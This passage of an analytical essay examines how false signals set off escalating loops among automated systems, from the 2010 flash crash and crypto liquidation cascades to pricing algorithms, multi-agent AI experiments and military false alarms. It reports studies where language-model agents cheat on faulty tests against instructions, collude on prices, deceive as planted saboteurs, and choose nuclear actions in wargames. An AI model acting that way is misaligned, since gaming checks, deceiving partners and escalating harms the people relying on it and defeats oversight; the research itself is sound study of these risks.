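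Purdy concluded that the crash could not be "laid wholly or mostly at Navinder Sarao's door", but he did not rule that Sarao had no effect. The extradition court did not need to settle that question. It had to decide whether the alleged conduct would also be a crime in England, and the US had to supply only information, not proof. Sarao lost the extradition case, and in November 2016 he pleaded guilty in Chicago to wire fraud and spoofing. The plea established that his orders were deceptive, but not whether the crash would have happened without them.

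### Measuring what the false orders did

To try to answer that, Aldrich and colleagues used order-book data from 34 trading days between April 2010 and August 2011 to measure how prices moved in the five seconds after a change in the balance between buy and sell orders. An extra 2,400 sell orders at the prices where Sarao usually placed his were associated with a fall of at most 0.0135 basis points (hundredths of 1%). The market fell by about 500 basis points in the crash, roughly 37,000 times as much.

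Even this tiny effect was statistically significant only if the sample included 6 May. The order book had also been lopsided on several days in late April and early May, when nothing dramatic happened. Aldrich and colleagues concluded that Sarao was very unlikely to have caused the crash and could not have foreseen it. Eric Hunsader, whose firm Nanex studied the day's trades, told Fortune (2016) that Sarao was only "a pinch of salt" in the recipe.

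One weakness of the measurement is that it averages over days when the market was mostly stable. When the loop gain is well below one, a small push fades, so the average effect will be small. The same push may matter much more when the gain is close to one and few buyers are left. Aldrich and colleagues concede something similar when they say nobody can disprove that some programs were searching for imbalances far from the front of the queue and left the market because of what they detected. They add that any of millions of actions that day could have tipped such a fragile market over.

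The timing doesn't settle whether Sarao caused the crash either. According to the CFTC, he switched off the layering program at about 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall. This could mean that his orders weren't the cause, or that the crash had become self-sustaining by then, as the persistence condition requires.

Aldrich and colleagues built a simple simulation to show that a crash can happen without false orders. When the price has dropped by two or more steps in a short time, each of two fast programs sells to everyone offering the highest buying price, then offers to buy one step lower. A single slower participant, who buys and sells at random, represents all other traders. Each run covers about 17 minutes of trading and counts as a crash if the price rises or falls by 5% within a minute.

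| Chance that the slower participant acts at each step | Runs that crash, balanced trading | Runs that crash, extra selling |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 2% |
| 70% | 11% | 22% |
| 50% | 53% | 68% |
| 10% | 80% | 92% |
| 1% | 97% | 99% |

The last column adds selling pressure modelled on the mutual fund's program. As the slower participant withdraws, almost any run of two falls in a row sets off the fast programs, and nobody is there to stop them. The simulation shows how two copies of a rule can drive a price down together without deception or news. Its percentages are not forecasts, because real markets, even those with many fast traders, do not crash in half of all 17-minute periods.

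The 2010 crash therefore meets the closed-loop condition and mostly meets the condition of automatic response. Sarao supplied a false input from outside, but nobody has shown that it set off the loop. Persistence is also uncertain, because the mutual fund's program, which most researchers regard as the trigger, was selling throughout.

### False headlines

Cause and effect are much clearer when the false signal is a news report. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and announced at about 1:07 p.m. New York time that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow Jones index of 30 large US companies fell about 145 points, or 1%, within a few minutes. S&P 500 companies temporarily lost roughly $136 billion in value, according to press reports. The agency and the White House quickly denied the story, and prices had fully recovered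 within about six minutes of the message. A group calling itself the Syrian Electronic Army claimed responsibility.

This case fully meets the outside-input condition, because the hackers sent a false story from a trusted source's own account. Trading programs that scan news for alarming words probably did some of the selling, given its speed, but people can also sell within seconds, and no public record separates the two. The falling price may have prompted other programs to sell, which would make a closed loop. The fall ended as soon as traders learned that the story was false, so any such loop had a gain below one, and the case does not meet the persistence condition.

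A false report can also drive prices up. On 7 April 2025, US shares were falling for a third day after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs. That morning a Fox News interviewer asked his economic adviser Kevin Hassett whether Trump would consider a 90-day pause, and Hassett replied that the president would decide. Shortly after 10 a.m. New York time, posts on the social network X turned this into a headline that Trump was considering a pause for every country except China. CNBC showed the headline on screen, and Reuters repeated it, citing CNBC.

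The S&P 500 had been down more than 4%, but within minutes of the headline it was up more than 3%, a swing that added over $2 trillion to the value of its companies. The White House then called the report fake news, and most of the gain disappeared within about half an hour of the first posts. People who bought near the top lost money to those who sold to them.

Nobody showed that this false headline was a deliberate spoof. Most likely, somebody misheard or misread the interview and others copied the mistake. The case also shows that plausibility can be a poor test of a report. A program that rejected Monday's headline because it seemed unlikely would have had the same reason to reject the true one on Wednesday, when Trump announced a 90-day pause for most countries, though not China.

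Both headlines moved prices sharply, but a denial was enough to reverse most of the damage. A denial reverses much less once programs have been forced to sell.

### False prices and forced sales

Many traders borrow to buy more than they could afford, and use what they bought as collateral for the loan. If the collateral's value falls too far, the lender sells it to get the money back. On cryptocurrency platforms, a program makes this sale, called a *liquidation*, without asking the borrower. The program relies on a *price feed*, a stream of data on the collateral's value, so anyone who can distort the feed can make the program sell.

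The forced sales then push the real price down, which can trigger more of them. If each 1% fall in the reported price forces the sale of another $20 million of a coin, and each $1 million sold lowers the real price by 0.04%, a 1% fall causes a further fall of 0.8%. The loop gain is then 0.8.

Suppose a manipulator makes the feed read 5% too low. The program sells $100 million of the coin, and the real price drops by 4%. If someone corrects the feed then, the selling stops, because the false 5% fall has already affected every borrower whom a real 4% fall would affect. If the feed keeps reading 5% too low, the real falls add to the false one, and the real price eventually falls by 20%.

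With fewer buyers, each $1 million sold might lower the price by 0.06%, which gives a loop gain of 1.2. The first forced sales then push the real price down by 6%, more than the false fall. Correcting the feed no longer helps, because the true price is now low enough to force more sales. The cascade continues until new buyers appear or there are no borrowers left to liquidate.

In May 2019, a very large sell order on the exchange Bitstamp drove its bitcoin price down by around a fifth within minutes. BitMEX, a separate exchange where people bet on bitcoin with borrowed money, included Bitstamp's price in its index, and its program closed more than $200 million of its customers' positions. Many traders suspected that the seller had placed bets on BitMEX beforehand and sold at a loss on Bitstamp to profit from them, but nobody proved it.

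In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg drove up the price of a thinly traded token. The lending platform Mango Markets' program valued his collateral at the inflated price, which allowed him to withdraw about $110 million of other people's deposits. He announced publicly that he had taken part and called it a profitable trading strategy. The program responded automatically to a manipulated price, but the case involved no exchange between two systems.

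The largest cascade so far followed real news. On 10 October 2025, President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and cryptocurrency prices plunged. According to the data firm CoinGlass, platforms liquidated more than $19 billion of leveraged positions over the next day, a record at the time.

During the crash, USDe, a token designed to be worth one dollar, fell to about 65 cents on Binance, the largest exchange. It stayed much closer to a dollar elsewhere. Binance valued its customers' collateral at the prices on its own order book, so it treated USDe as having lost a third of its value and forcibly closed the positions of customers who had used it to back their loans. The founder of the company behind USDe blamed Binance's price feed and said the token was sound.

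Some traders went further and alleged a planned attack. They pointed out that Binance had announced days earlier that it would change how it valued such tokens, so anyone who wanted to exploit the old method knew they had little time left. Binance denied that the feed had caused the crash. It said that the wider market had reached its lowest point before USDe and two similar tokens lost their value, and that it had paid affected customers about $283 million in compensation.

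Binance had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the order of events supports it, since something that happened after the low cannot have caused it. The compensation was also only about 1.5% of the value liquidated across all platforms, although it covered only certain customers, so it does not fully measure the harm. The feed probably worsened losses for some people on one exchange, but the available evidence does not show that it started the crash, or that anyone planned it.

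People on Binance did sell USDe for 65 cents, so the price was not forged in the way a packet can be. The mistake was to treat a price from a few desperate sales on one exchange as the value of every token held there. Comparing the feed with prices elsewhere would have caught this, but checking that it came from Binance would not have.

### Warnings about AI trading

Officials worry that newer AI systems will make such crashes more common. In July 2026 Tobias Adrian, the departing head of the International Monetary Fund's work on financial markets, warned of herding and flash crashes as market participants adopt AI, according to the German news report *Flash Crash durch KI-Integration* (2026). One of his concerns was concentration. If many firms rely on a few similar models, the same false signal may make them all sell at once. This is closer to herding than to escalation, but it could start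 a loop by moving the price far enough to force more sales.

The IMF reported in October 2024 that investment funds run with AI replaced their holdings about once a month on average, while other actively managed funds took more than a year. Faster trading is not dangerous in itself, and the IMF also expected AI to make markets more efficient. A separate concern is that a trading model could become a spoofer without being told to. The Bank of England warned in April 2025 that a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to bring it about.

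These are forecasts by people whose job is to look for risks to financial stability. None of them reported a crash that AI trading was known to have caused.

### Where the comparison with two rivals breaks down

A seller in a falling market is not retaliating against anyone. The high-frequency traders who passed contracts to each other in 2010 were getting rid of something they didn't want to hold, and they couldn't see who was on the other side. Attribution therefore plays no part, though it matters a great deal when one company's program has to decide whom to attack. Traders who learn that a price fall began with a forgery may buy, but learning that an attack began with a forgery doesn't undo the attack.

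In markets, a falling price also eventually attracts buyers, who help push it back up. A share that falls by 20% for no reason is a bargain, although buyers may arrive late, as they did in 2010. In the invented example of the freight and payroll companies, no outsider can make money by absorbing the attacks as they get bigger. Quick recoveries in markets are therefore poor evidence that an exchange of attacks between two rivals would also settle down.

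The number of participants also matters. A market with thousands of traders can lose several of them and continue, and the effects of their different rules partly cancel out. Two responders lack that variety, but either can end the exchange by switching off, whereas a trader who stops buying during a crash makes the crash worse for everyone else.

Above all, traders on an exchange share an operator that can halt them at once and cancel trades afterwards. Two companies or two governments usually have no such operator above them, and nobody can undo an attack that has already disabled a hospital's computers.

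The comparison with markets works best for showing how fast a loop escalates and how it works. Programs that each follow a sensible rule can produce an extreme result in seconds, and a rule that is harmless in a liquid market can be dangerous in a thin one. Both points apply whether the programs are selling shares or firing weapons at each other.

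## What learning agents do when a signal is false

A program trained by reinforcement learning can learn to retaliate without anyone writing that rule into it. In *multi-agent reinforcement learning*, several agents train together, and each agent's reward depends on what the others do. If retaliating against a rival makes the rival behave better, and this increases the agent's reward, the agent will retaliate more often.

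*Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (2026) summarizes early work, which found that cooperation was harder to learn than defection. In 2017 Leibo and colleagues introduced *sequential social dilemmas*, which spread the choice between cooperating and defecting over many small actions. Agents that learned independently ended up defecting, although they would all have earned more by cooperating. A year later Foerster and colleagues proposed LOLA, an *opponent-shaping* method in which an agent predicts how its opponent will learn from their next encounter and acts to steer that learning towards cooperation.

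### The forced price cut

The closest controlled test of learned retaliation comes from economics. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let two pricing programs compete in a simulated market. The programs started with no information about the market and could not communicate.

Each program chose among 15 prices, from 1.43 to 1.97, and remembered only the two prices from the previous round. That makes 225 possible situations. For every price in every situation, the program kept a score, $Q$. After charging price $a$ in situation $s$, earning a profit of $\pi$ and arriving in situation $s'$, it replaced the old score with

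$$(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

In the main experiment $\alpha$ was 0.15, so each new experience counted for 15% of the score. The last term is the best score available in the new situation, multiplied by the discount factor $\delta = 0.95$. This term lets a program learn that a price cut raises profit now but leads to a price war.

The programs began by picking prices at random and gradually switched to the ones with the highest scores. Training ended when neither program's preferred price had changed in any situation for 100,000 rounds. At one mid-range setting this took 850,000 rounds on average, or about 19 months at one price change a minute. By then the programs' profits were typically 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Programs without a memory, which could not retaliate, kept their prices close to the competitive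 level.

The researchers then took 1,000 trained pairs and forced one program in each to cut its price for a single round, while its rival followed its learned rule. Where both programs had been charging 1.78, the rival cut its price by about 13% in the next round, to roughly 1.54. The first program, now free to choose again, charged slightly more than that. Both then raised their prices gradually, and in most cases the price war ended after five to seven rounds. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and lowered the first program's discounted profits by 3% to 4% on average.

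The size of the first price cut hardly affected the rival's response. From 1.78, the rival cut its price by 13% whether the other program had dropped to 1.43 or only one step, to 1.74. The smaller cut, of 0.04, led to a cut of about 0.23, nearly six times as large. If the next response had grown by the same factor, it would have reached the lowest price allowed, but the disturbance shrank instead. Measuring only the first response would have led to a false prediction of runaway escalation.

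Forcing the price cut for five rounds gave a similar pattern. With three or four programs in the market, the punishments tended to be longer and harsher, but prices still recovered.

This exchange meets the automatic-response and closed-loop conditions but fails the persistence condition because it dies out. It only partly meets the outside-input condition. The experimenters intervened from outside, but the price cut was real and both programs had a record of it, whereas a spoofer would show the rival a cut that never happened.

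The published results also indicate what one forged price would do. If a spoofer shows program A a false low price for program B, A cuts its price, while B sees nothing unusual and keeps its price high. From the next round on, both programs read the true prices, which are one of the 225 possible situations. In 92% of sessions, the programs returned to their usual prices from every situation. At least 92% of trained pairs would therefore recover from a single forgery, provided they had stopped learning.

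### Why the price war ended

Calvano and colleagues never observed programs that punished a single price cut forever. They attribute this to training, in which each program kept trying random prices, so two unforgiving programs would have spent most of their time in a price war. Forgiveness helped the programs for the same reason that it helps players in a noisy prisoner's dilemma. A pair that trained without random price cuts might not learn to recover from them.

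The set-up also favoured recovery. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, point out that two fixed rules and 225 possible situations must eventually produce a repeating cycle. A price war could have lasted forever at the lowest price, but it could not have kept growing. To find out how much the training contributed, they gave 1,024 pairs random scores in place of learned ones. After a forced price cut, these untrained pairs returned to exactly their earlier prices in 70% of trials, taking 14 rounds on average, compared with 99% of trials and about five rounds for trained pairs.

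It is also doubtful that the price war is a punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of programs and reproduced the original pattern, with the rival cutting its price in 1,013 of them. When they instead forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level, which benefits the rival, the rival still cut its price in 960 pairs, to about 1.51. Epivent and Lambin had found the same thing earlier.

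Calvano and colleagues had argued that the programs punish small price cuts, because prices then fall further than the original cut, which wouldn't happen if the system were merely returning to its usual prices. The response to price rises weakens this argument but doesn't refute it, since a strict rule could punish any departure from the usual price. But the threat of punishment doesn't deter much. A one-round cut was unprofitable in 92% of the new pairs, yet the best possible plan for exploiting the other program raised profits by 17.5% on average. The programs had stopped experimenting before they found that plan.

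If any unusual price starts a price war, a spoofer can set one off with a forged concession as effectively as with a forged attack.

The recovery also depends on whether the programs trained together. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched programs from different training runs, the average price fell from 67% of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels to 13%, and prices fluctuated so much that a forced cut made no visible difference. The freight company's and the payroll company's programs would also come from different training runs unless the two companies had trained them together, so the quick recoveries in these experiments are weak evidence about how those programs would behave.

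Other pricing programs have learned similar rules. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports a price war followed by recovery in every retained run, with less variation than in the original experiments. The program in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) learned to punish a deviation for one round and then forgive it.

### Retaliation by language models

Language models can keep prices high without this kind of training. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that language-model sellers sometimes drifted into tacit collusion, and that warning them against it was often not enough to prevent it. But high prices alone don't show how a seller would respond to a false signal.

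*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which the experimenters' software controlled a language model's opponent for two rounds. The payoffs match those of two firms that each choose how much to produce, and their combined payoff is highest when each produces 3.75 units. The opponent first produced 5.625, and the model responded with 5. The opponent then produced 2.5, and the model returned to 3.75. The model's increase above 3.75 was 1.25, two-thirds of the opponent's increase of 1.875. This is a single response, and the scripted opponent did not react to it.

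The outcome can be worse when agents respond to each other. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had pairs of agents play 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. All the agents ran the small model Gemma 3 12B, and the software flipped one move in ten at random. In one game without messages, an agent defected in round 6 to test its opponent. The two then retaliated out of step, much as tit-for-tat players do after an error. By round 20 each had decided that the other was unlikely to cooperate again, and they defected until the end.

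When the agents could message each other, their chance of returning to cooperation after a mutual defection rose from 9% to 22%. The messages helped because these agents almost always kept their promises. Agents that the researchers had told to deceive broke 84% of their promises.

These games meet the conditions of automatic response and a closed loop. They had no spoofer, because a flipped move was a real move that counted towards both scores. It is unclear whether they meet the persistence condition, because random errors continued throughout and might have helped keep the agents fighting. The agents also couldn't escalate beyond mutual defection, because they had only two moves.

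### Altered observations and false messages

Many researchers have tampered with what learning agents observe, but they have mostly measured how much worse the agents perform. In *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025) altered agents' observations so that teammates perceived their surroundings inconsistently. This stopped the agents from working together across 22 test environments, even though the attacker had no access to their learned rules. *To trust or not to trust* (2025) covers attacks that intercept and rewrite messages between language-model agents, and scores the attacks by how often the system refuses a task or gets it wrong.

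If two robots drop a box because each misjudges the other's position, they have performed worse but haven't necessarily escalated. Escalation occurs only if one robot's mistake makes the other act more harmfully, which in turn makes the first act more harmfully. A lower team score can't distinguish escalation from poor performance because it doesn't show which robot harmed which, or in what order.

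*Security Against Impersonation Attacks in Distributed Systems* (2017) models an outside impersonator in a network of agents that each try to make the same choice as their neighbours. The impersonator poses as a friendly neighbour that always makes the worse choice, which leads some agents to make that choice too. The agents can't attack each other, so the false signal can't start a fight between them.

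*Adversarial Attacks in Cooperative AI* (2021) describes something closer to provocation, an attack that would alter agents' observations step by step until they switch from cooperating to defecting. In *PIMbot* (2023), robots could reward each other for helping, and an adversarial robot's behaviour led the others to give smaller and smaller rewards. Cooperation declined over time, but the adversary was one of the participants and didn't withdraw after starting the decline.

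Agents that keep learning can adapt to false signals. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a self-interested agent learned to send its teammates false messages, but only when the agents were competing for resources. The cooperative agents could counteract the false messages after further training.

Identifying a saboteur may not be enough to limit the harm it does. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five language-model agents play a series of negotiation games while one of them secretly tried to prevent any agreement. The others kept trust scores and identified the saboteur within a few games, but agreement rates rose, by up to 23 percentage points, only when the agents' instructions also explained how to use the scores. The saboteur in this study acted under its own name. If a spoofer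 forged another agent's messages, the same trust scores would turn the group against an innocent member.

A marketplace simulation comes closest to the case of an outsider setting two agents against each other. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) had 18 language-model agents trade three goods over 200 rounds and added up to 16 saboteurs during the run. Agents could use a neutral mediator that guaranteed both sides of a trade. One version of the saboteurs lied to both members of a trading pair. The most effective version cited a real trade and added an uncheckable claim, such as that a partner was saving its best offers for someone else. It also made tempting offers that it never honoured.

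Under that attack, trades between honest agents in rounds 51 to 100 fell from 1,912 to 1,367. Over the whole run, honest agents' gains were 13.3% lower than with simple saboteurs that only cheated on trades, but the market didn't collapse. The saboteurs were themselves traders in the market and never stopped lying, so the simulation doesn't test whether distrust would have continued without new lies. Ng and Shen also ran each version only once, so chance could account for a good part of the 13.3%. The same is true of the 14% by which their crudest lying saboteurs appeared to *raise* honest agents' gains, which Ng and Shen attribute to the extra trading.

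### Copying among language models

False claims can also spread between agents that are not in conflict. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) gave 1,317 questions to a group of six language-model agents that read each other's answers over five rounds. It estimated a *reproduction number* for their false claims, a term from epidemiology for the average number of new cases that each case causes. The number was 1.08 without a defence, and 1.21 when a few agents had most of the connections. A defence that checked claims against outside sources, gave less weight to unreliable agents and isolated some of them reduced these figures to 0.81 and 0.92.

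A reproduction number, like loop gain, has a threshold of one. At 1.08, false claims grow slowly, by about 47% in five rounds if each generation of copies takes one round.

Cheating can spread quickly between agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to write code for problems that included a faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating. Their instructions forbade cheating. Of the agents who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly all the cheats, 34% of the agents who saw a cheat still cheated. Models differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated.

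Vaid also planted one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the work of six neighbours. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round afterwards to 30% three rounds later, or by about 40% a round. Copying may not explain all of the rise, because seeing honest teammates fail the test also made agents more likely to cheat. When honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%. The planted agent cheated in every round, so it is unclear whether the cheating would have continued without it.

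Both studies measure imitation, not retaliation, so a reproduction number of 1.08 doesn't measure loop gain between two rivals. Imitation could still contribute to a fight between them. Suppose the payroll company uses six agents to watch its network, and one of them reports an attack that was forged to look like it came from the freight company. If the other five repeat the claim, a program that retaliates only when most of its agents agree will treat one forgery as six independent reports.

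### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which a separate spoofer deceives one of two responders and then stops. It would not be hard to build one with two agents that each guard a simulated network and choose whether to ignore an attack, block it, question the other side or counterattack at any strength from 0 to 10,000. The range should be wide because a fight that starts near the maximum has little room to escalate. Each agent should gain from deterring real attacks and lose from long fights, so that the best choice isn't obviously to always fight or never fight.

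The experimenters would compare several treatments, each with a single intervention at the start:

| Treatment | What agent A observes | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | Normal traffic | How often the pair fights anyway |
| Forged attack | One attack under agent B's name | The effect of the spoofer |
| Forced attack | The same attack, which B really sends | Whether B's record of its own attack helps the pair recover |
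| Unknown sender | The same attack under a stranger's name | Whether A has to blame B for a fight to start |
| Recording | The forged attack, then B's replies from an earlier run | Whether the fight needs a closed loop |

In the last treatment, B's messages are a recording, so they don't depend on what A does. If A escalates just as much against the recording, feedback between the two isn't driving the escalation.

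To measure loop gain, let $h_k$ be the average strength of A's counterattacks on its $k$th turn after the forgery, and $h_k^0$ the same average in the runs without an attack. The forgery's remaining effect is $d_k = h_k - h_k^0$, and the loop gain over one round trip is

$$g_k = \frac{d_{k+1}}{d_k}$$

If the effect goes from 100 to 80 to 64, the gain is 0.8 and the exchange is fading. The experimenters should follow the exchange for many turns, since the first response in the pricing experiments was misleading. They should leave out turns when the agents have reached maximum strength, because the gain is then one, which looks like an echo even if the exchange was a runaway until that point.

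Researchers could check the result by testing each agent alone. If A answers recorded attacks with 1.2 times their strength and B with 0.7 times, the predicted loop gain is the product, 0.84. A much higher gain when the two interact would mean that they become more aggressive as they fight. Researchers should also run the same procedure on pairs of simple programs with known loop gains of 0.9 and 1.1, to confirm that it can tell a fading exchange from a growing one.

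Rare disasters may not show up in an average, so the experimenters would also need to count how many individual runs escalate. If one run in a hundred does, 300 runs give a 95% chance of seeing at least one. They should test agents that trained together and agents that didn't, and use forgeries of several sizes in case escalation starts only above a certain size. Some runs should include real, sustained attacks by B, because an agent that ignores everything would never escalate but would be useless as a guard.

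## False alarms and third parties in military crises

A *catalytic war* is one that a third state or group sets off between two powers. Cold War strategists took the name from chemistry, where a catalyst starts a reaction and comes out unchanged. No catalytic nuclear war has happened, so the evidence about the danger comes from theory, false alarms with innocent causes, and simulated crises.

### Catalytic war

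In *Thinking About the Unthinkable* (1962), the American strategist Herman Kahn listed catalytic war as one of four ways a nuclear war might start. The main Cold War fear about catalytic war, according to the Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, was that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately draw the United States and the Soviet Union into a major nuclear exchange. It might, for example, explode a bomb in an American port so that Washington would blame Moscow.

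Many people considered catalytic nuclear war unworkable because few groups could get hold of a nuclear weapon, as Johnson (2021) acknowledges in *'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*. Johnson argues that digital deception is becoming an easier way to start such a war because officials now receive more data than they can check, nuclear command systems are becoming more automated, and forged video and audio are getting cheaper and more convincing. The Modern War Institute article summarises this argument.

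The article describes three invented scenarios. In the first, a group attacks two rival states' computers and makes each attack look like the other state's work. One state fears a larger attack and strikes first, which the other sees as unprovoked aggression. In the second, fake satellite images posted online during a crisis seem to show a state moving its mobile missile launchers. In the third, a state hires hackers to plant a fake video in a rival's intelligence system. The video shows another country's generals planning a surprise attack.

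These scenarios can be disastrous even without a long exchange. The freight and payroll companies' programs did little damage in their first few replies, but a single mistaken missile strike could kill thousands of people. The country it hit would then have a real attack to respond to, even if someone exposed the forgery an hour later.

The scenarios include little explanation of why leaders would go to war over one video or a few images. Leaders would prefer to strike first only if they believed both that an attack was coming and that waiting would be worse. Johnson accepts that the forgery could also fail if analysts detected it or the accused state privately reassured the other state.

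One real incident had the beginnings of a catalytic crisis. In 2016 a website called AWD News falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry said the report was false, and the exchange ended there. The case at least partly meets the outside-input condition, though it is unclear whether the site meant to provoke anyone. It meets none of the other conditions, because a person wrote the minister's reply and Israel answered with a denial instead of a threat.

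### The alarms of 1979 and 1983

During the Cold War, a country under missile attack would have had 10 to 30 minutes before the warheads arrived, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017). Officers had to check the warning quickly enough to leave their leaders time to respond.

Early on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian air defence command in Colorado, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. So did screens at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the US bomber and missile forces. Officers checked the raw data from the warning satellites, contacted the radar stations, and found no sign of any missiles. After about six minutes they concluded that there was no attack. By then fighter aircraft had begun taking off. The president's emergency command plane also took off without the president on board.

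The attack shown on the screens was simulated data from a training exercise tape. The data had got into the live warning system, which passed it on to the other command posts. The matching screens did not confirm an attack, because they were all showing the same tape. The satellites and radars provided an independent check because the tape had not affected them.

The best-known Soviet false alarm happened in a bunker near Moscow on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was monitoring data from satellites designed to detect American missile launches. Just after midnight, a siren sounded and the word "Launch" appeared on the screen (World Economic Forum, 2018). The system eventually reported five missiles in all.

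Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that he expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles, that he didn't fully trust the new system, and that the staff watching the satellite images could see no missile. Ground radars couldn't confirm or rule out an attack at first, because missiles on the other side of the world would still have been below their horizon. He wasn't certain he was right until more than 20 minutes had passed and nothing had arrived. The satellite system had misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of rocket engines.

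Petrov's job was to advise his superiors. He could not have launched anything himself, and they might have doubted the alarm even if he hadn't.

The chance that an alarm is real depends on what else is happening. Suppose a satellite system raises a false alarm on one night in a thousand and never misses a real attack. If the chance of an attack on a calm night is one in a million, an alarm has only about a 0.1% chance of being real. If a crisis raises the chance of an attack to one in a hundred, the same alarm has a 91% chance of being real. If radars that would miss a real attack only 1% of the time then detect nothing, that chance falls to 9%.

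A spoofer would therefore do best to wait for a crisis, and would probably have to deceive radars as well as satellites. Feeding false data into a system shared by several command posts, as happened by accident in 1979, would make the false warning look better confirmed than it was.

Neither alarm involved a third party sending false signals, and neither side reacted to the other, so these cases don't show an escalation loop. But the American precautions in 1979 could have started one if Soviet forces had been set to raise their alert automatically whenever American aircraft took off in large numbers. The Americans would soon have detected a real Soviet alert in addition to the false alarm.

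The good outcomes are also weaker evidence than they seem. If officers had a 10% chance of getting such a decision badly wrong, they would still get two in a row right 81% of the time.

### Flash war

A *flash war* is a war that automated weapons start or widen before people can stop them. The term comes from the stock market's flash crash of 2010, and *Army of None* (2018), a book by the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre, compares the two. Like trading firms, rival militaries want to react faster than each other and keep their software secret, but they have no equivalent of an exchange that can halt trading.

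Altmann and Sauer start from the same race for speed. A weapon that must wait for a distant operator will tend to lose to one that doesn't, so each side has a reason to remove the operator. Suppose two groups of armed drones face each other three kilometres apart during a crisis. If their missiles travel at a kilometre a second, each side has three seconds to react to a launch, which is too little time for a person to investigate.

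The two sides have never been able to test their software together. One drone mistakes a flash of sunlight for a launch and fires. The other side's drones detect a real attack and fire back, so the first side's drones are now under real attack too and respond. By the time the commanders hear about the exchange, both sides have lost equipment and each has records showing that the other fired. Each side may then attack larger targets, partly because it fears the other is about to do the same.

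A spoofer could forge the signal of a missile launch, deliberately causing the kind of false alarm that the sunlight caused by accident. Leys discusses the spoofing of autonomous weapons and the risk of a "flash crash" between them under separate headings in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, but spoofing could cause such a crash.

The supply of missiles partly limits how far a flash war can escalate. If each side has 100 drones with two missiles each, they can fire at most 400 missiles, however strongly each side reacts to the other's fire. Two internet servers, by contrast, can exchange messages indefinitely because sending a message doesn't use up a limited supply. A drone battle can grow into a war only if other automated forces are free to join in or people decide to send more forces.

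Flash war remains a prediction. In Altmann and Sauer's view, fully autonomous weapons were not yet operational when they wrote, and they based their argument on Cold War experience and the behaviour of remotely controlled drones.

### RAND's war game

The American research organisation RAND explored the problem in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), which describes a war game about a future crisis in East Asia. Human players acted as governments whose forces made wide use of AI and autonomous weapons, and they could choose how much these systems did without human approval.

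Players in the RAND game used their weapons' autonomy settings to send messages. Giving weapons more freedom showed resolve, much as putting bombers on alert does. But it also made the weapons more likely to respond to a mistake, so a step meant to deter an attack made an accidental one more likely. RAND reports that the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. It also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

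One game can show that something is possible, but not how likely it is. Nobody replayed the crisis with slower weapons to see whether it would have escalated anyway. The autonomous weapons were also imaginary, so their behavior depended on assumptions. The game had no spoofer. RAND called the work exploratory and recommended playing more scenarios.

RAND also notes that past cases of autonomous systems hitting friendly forces or civilians may offer insights into accidents with more advanced systems. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the plane as a missile that attacks radars, and the operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Within days, an American F-16 pilot, warned that a radar had locked on to the plane, fired a missile at the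 radar, which belonged to another Patriot battery.

In these accidents, an air-defence system attacked a harmless plane and a plane attacked a friendly air-defence system. Each kind of attack could provoke the other in a loop, but the accidents happened separately, people approved the shots, and the forces were on the same side and could talk to each other afterwards.

### Language models as governments

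Researchers can use language models to simulate a crisis many times. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) put eight copies of one model in charge of eight invented nations. Over 14 turns, each nation chose from 27 actions ranging from disarmament to a nuclear attack. The study tested five models, all of them now old, and ran each one ten times in each of three starting situations.

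Every model built up its military over time, even in runs that began peacefully. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 took about one nuclear action per run. A version of GPT-4 without safety training took nuclear actions far more often, making up about 7% of its actions.

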